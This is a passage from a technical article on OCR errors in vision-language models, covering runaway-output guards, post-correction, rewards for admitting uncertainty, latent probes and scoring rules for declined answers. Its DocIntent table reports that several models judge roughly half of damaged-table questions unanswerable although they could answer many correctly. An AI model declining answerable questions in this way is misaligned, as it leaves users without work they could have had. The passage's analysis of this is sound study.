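In Singh's Devanagari test, a single runaway output accounted for nearly all of DeepSeek-OCR's mean character error rate (CER) under blur. Unlimited-OCR, which has a guard against runaway output, never wrote more than 3.8 times the length of the correct text, so no one sentence could add more than 3.8 percentage points to its mean CER over 100 sentences.

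The sentence is still wrong and someone has to transcribe it again, so the guard improves the mean CER much more than the share of usable pages. The guard can also cause errors. A receipt may list the same loaf at 2.49 on three lines, and a strict guard could make the model change or skip the second and third. Blocking only long sequences, or only those repeated within a short stretch of text, lowers this risk.

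### Correcting the transcript afterwards

In post-correction, a second model rewrites the transcript without seeing the image. It learns from pairs of faulty and correct text, usually from one OCR engine, and can improve only that engine's transcripts as a result.

For example, suppose engine A often reads "m" as "rn", and of 100 places where it writes "rn", the page has "m" in 80. A corrector that changes every "rn" to "m" reduces the errors from 80 to 20. If engine B seldom makes this mistake, and only 5 of its 100 "rn" readings are wrong, the same corrector raises its errors from 5 to 95.

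A real corrector also uses the surrounding words, which would prevent many of these false corrections but would seldom help with prices and codes. Anyone who adds a corrector should test it with the engine they use and score numbers separately from words.

### Rewarding a model for admitting uncertainty

Sometimes the image no longer contains the answer, and neither repair nor training can recover it. KIE-HVQA (June 2025) tests whether models detect this when extracting information from identity cards, invoices and prescriptions with simulated damage. An invented digit in such documents could identify the wrong person or lead to the wrong payment or dose.

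The benchmark's creators also trained a model with a reward for expressing uncertainty about unreadable text. It scored roughly 28 points higher than GPT-4o on the benchmark. This shows that a model can learn the behaviour, but it is weaker evidence of how the two models compare in general, because only the first was trained for this task. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

A reward changes what the model gains from guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *w* points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns more than declining on average only when

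*p* > *w* / (1 + *w*)

Under ordinary exact match, *w* is 0, so even a wild guess is worth making. If *w* is 3, the model should answer only when *p* is above 75%. In the earlier example, the model gave a probability of 71% to 2.99 when the faint price was 2.98, so it would answer incorrectly under exact match but decline to answer when *w* is 3.

### Signals of a likely misreading

A rule like this needs a good estimate of *p*. A latent probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal vectors as input, could provide one. To build a probe for OCR errors, a developer runs the model on pages with known text, saves the vectors behind each character the model writes and labels the character right or wrong. The probe learns to predict the label and can then flag doubtful characters on new pages.

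The model's internal state may contain useful signals. In the counting experiment by Zhou, Zhang and Wang, probes often found the true number even when the model wrote a different one. That task involved counting legs rather than reading prices, so a probe for text needs its own test on damaged pages.

Misread characters are rare, so even a good probe can raise many false alarms. On a page of 1,000 characters with ten errors, a probe that catches eight of them and wrongly flags 3% of the correct characters would flag about 38, of which only about one in five would be misread. Checking 38 characters is still much quicker than checking all 1,000. An OCR+LLM pipeline could also use the flags to mark unclear digits for the language model. Probes require access to a model's internal vectors, which commercial providers generally don't give.

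Users of closed models can prompt the model to state whether it can answer a question from a damaged image. *DocIntent* does this in its first step, which serves as a simple test of stated confidence. The paper reports how accurately each model answered the questions it judged answerable and those it judged unanswerable, with no image repair. The table gives the results for photographed tables, where every answer is either right or wrong. The share of questions judged unanswerable is calculated from the other scores.

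| Model | Judged unanswerable | Accuracy on those questions | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 46% | 87.6% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 57.6% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51% | 50.4% | 78.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 44.7% | 77.1% |

All four models were less accurate on the questions they judged unanswerable, so their judgments are informative, but they are much too cautious to use as a rule for declining. With that rule, Gemini-3.1-Pro would refuse nearly half of the questions, although it could answer seven out of eight of those correctly. The prompt offered repair tools, so the models could express doubt without having to decline. They might have expressed less doubt if the alternative had been to give no answer.

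The models in the chart tests by Shin and colleagues had the opposite problem and almost never warned about noise or compression. Because models express doubt at such different rates across tests, a developer has to set the threshold using images like those the system will receive.

### Scoring a model that can decline

Accuracy and retention both penalise a model for declining to answer, even when this prevents harm. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about receipts. On clean images it gets 90 right and 10 wrong. On damaged images it gets 70 right and 30 wrong. A second version answers identically on clean images but declines 30 of the questions about damaged ones, of which it would have answered 10 correctly and 20 incorrectly.

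| Images and model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, either version | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | – |
| Damaged, always answers | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 0.78 |
| Damaged, can decline | 60 | 10 | 30 | 60% | 0.67 |

The second version looks less robust on both measures, but it gives a third as many wrong answers. When it answers, it is right 86% of the time, compared with 70% for the first version. OCR-Robust would also rank it lower, because its metrics give no credit for declining to answer.

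A score that subtracts a penalty for wrong answers gives credit for this caution:

score = (right − *w* × wrong) / number of questions

With *w* = 1, the clean score is 0.80. On damaged images, the version that always answers scores 0.40 and the one that can decline scores 0.50. Retention calculated from these scores is 0.50 and 0.63, respectively, which reverses their order. The two versions score the same on damaged images when *w* is 0.5, and the one that can decline scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is larger than that.

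Declining also has a downside, because someone then has to read the receipt or take another photograph. If each declined question loses 0.2 points, the cautious version is better only when *w* is above 0.8. A wrong price on a shopping list may do little more harm than a missing one, but *w* should be far higher for the dose on a prescription.

The same calculation shows when a model's stated doubts are worth acting on. Ignoring the cost of checking, declining a group of questions raises the score only if

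*w* > accuracy on those questions / (1 − accuracy on those questions)

For photographed tables that the models judged unanswerable, the break-even value is 0.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.0 for GPT-5.2 and 7.1 for Gemini-3.1-Pro. Gemini-3.1-Pro should therefore decline to answer questions about these tables only if a wrong answer does at least about seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

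The appropriate penalty differs between users, so a benchmark can report the numbers of correct, wrong and declined answers for each condition and let readers choose *w*. It should also report these numbers for clean images, because a model that declines every question makes no errors.
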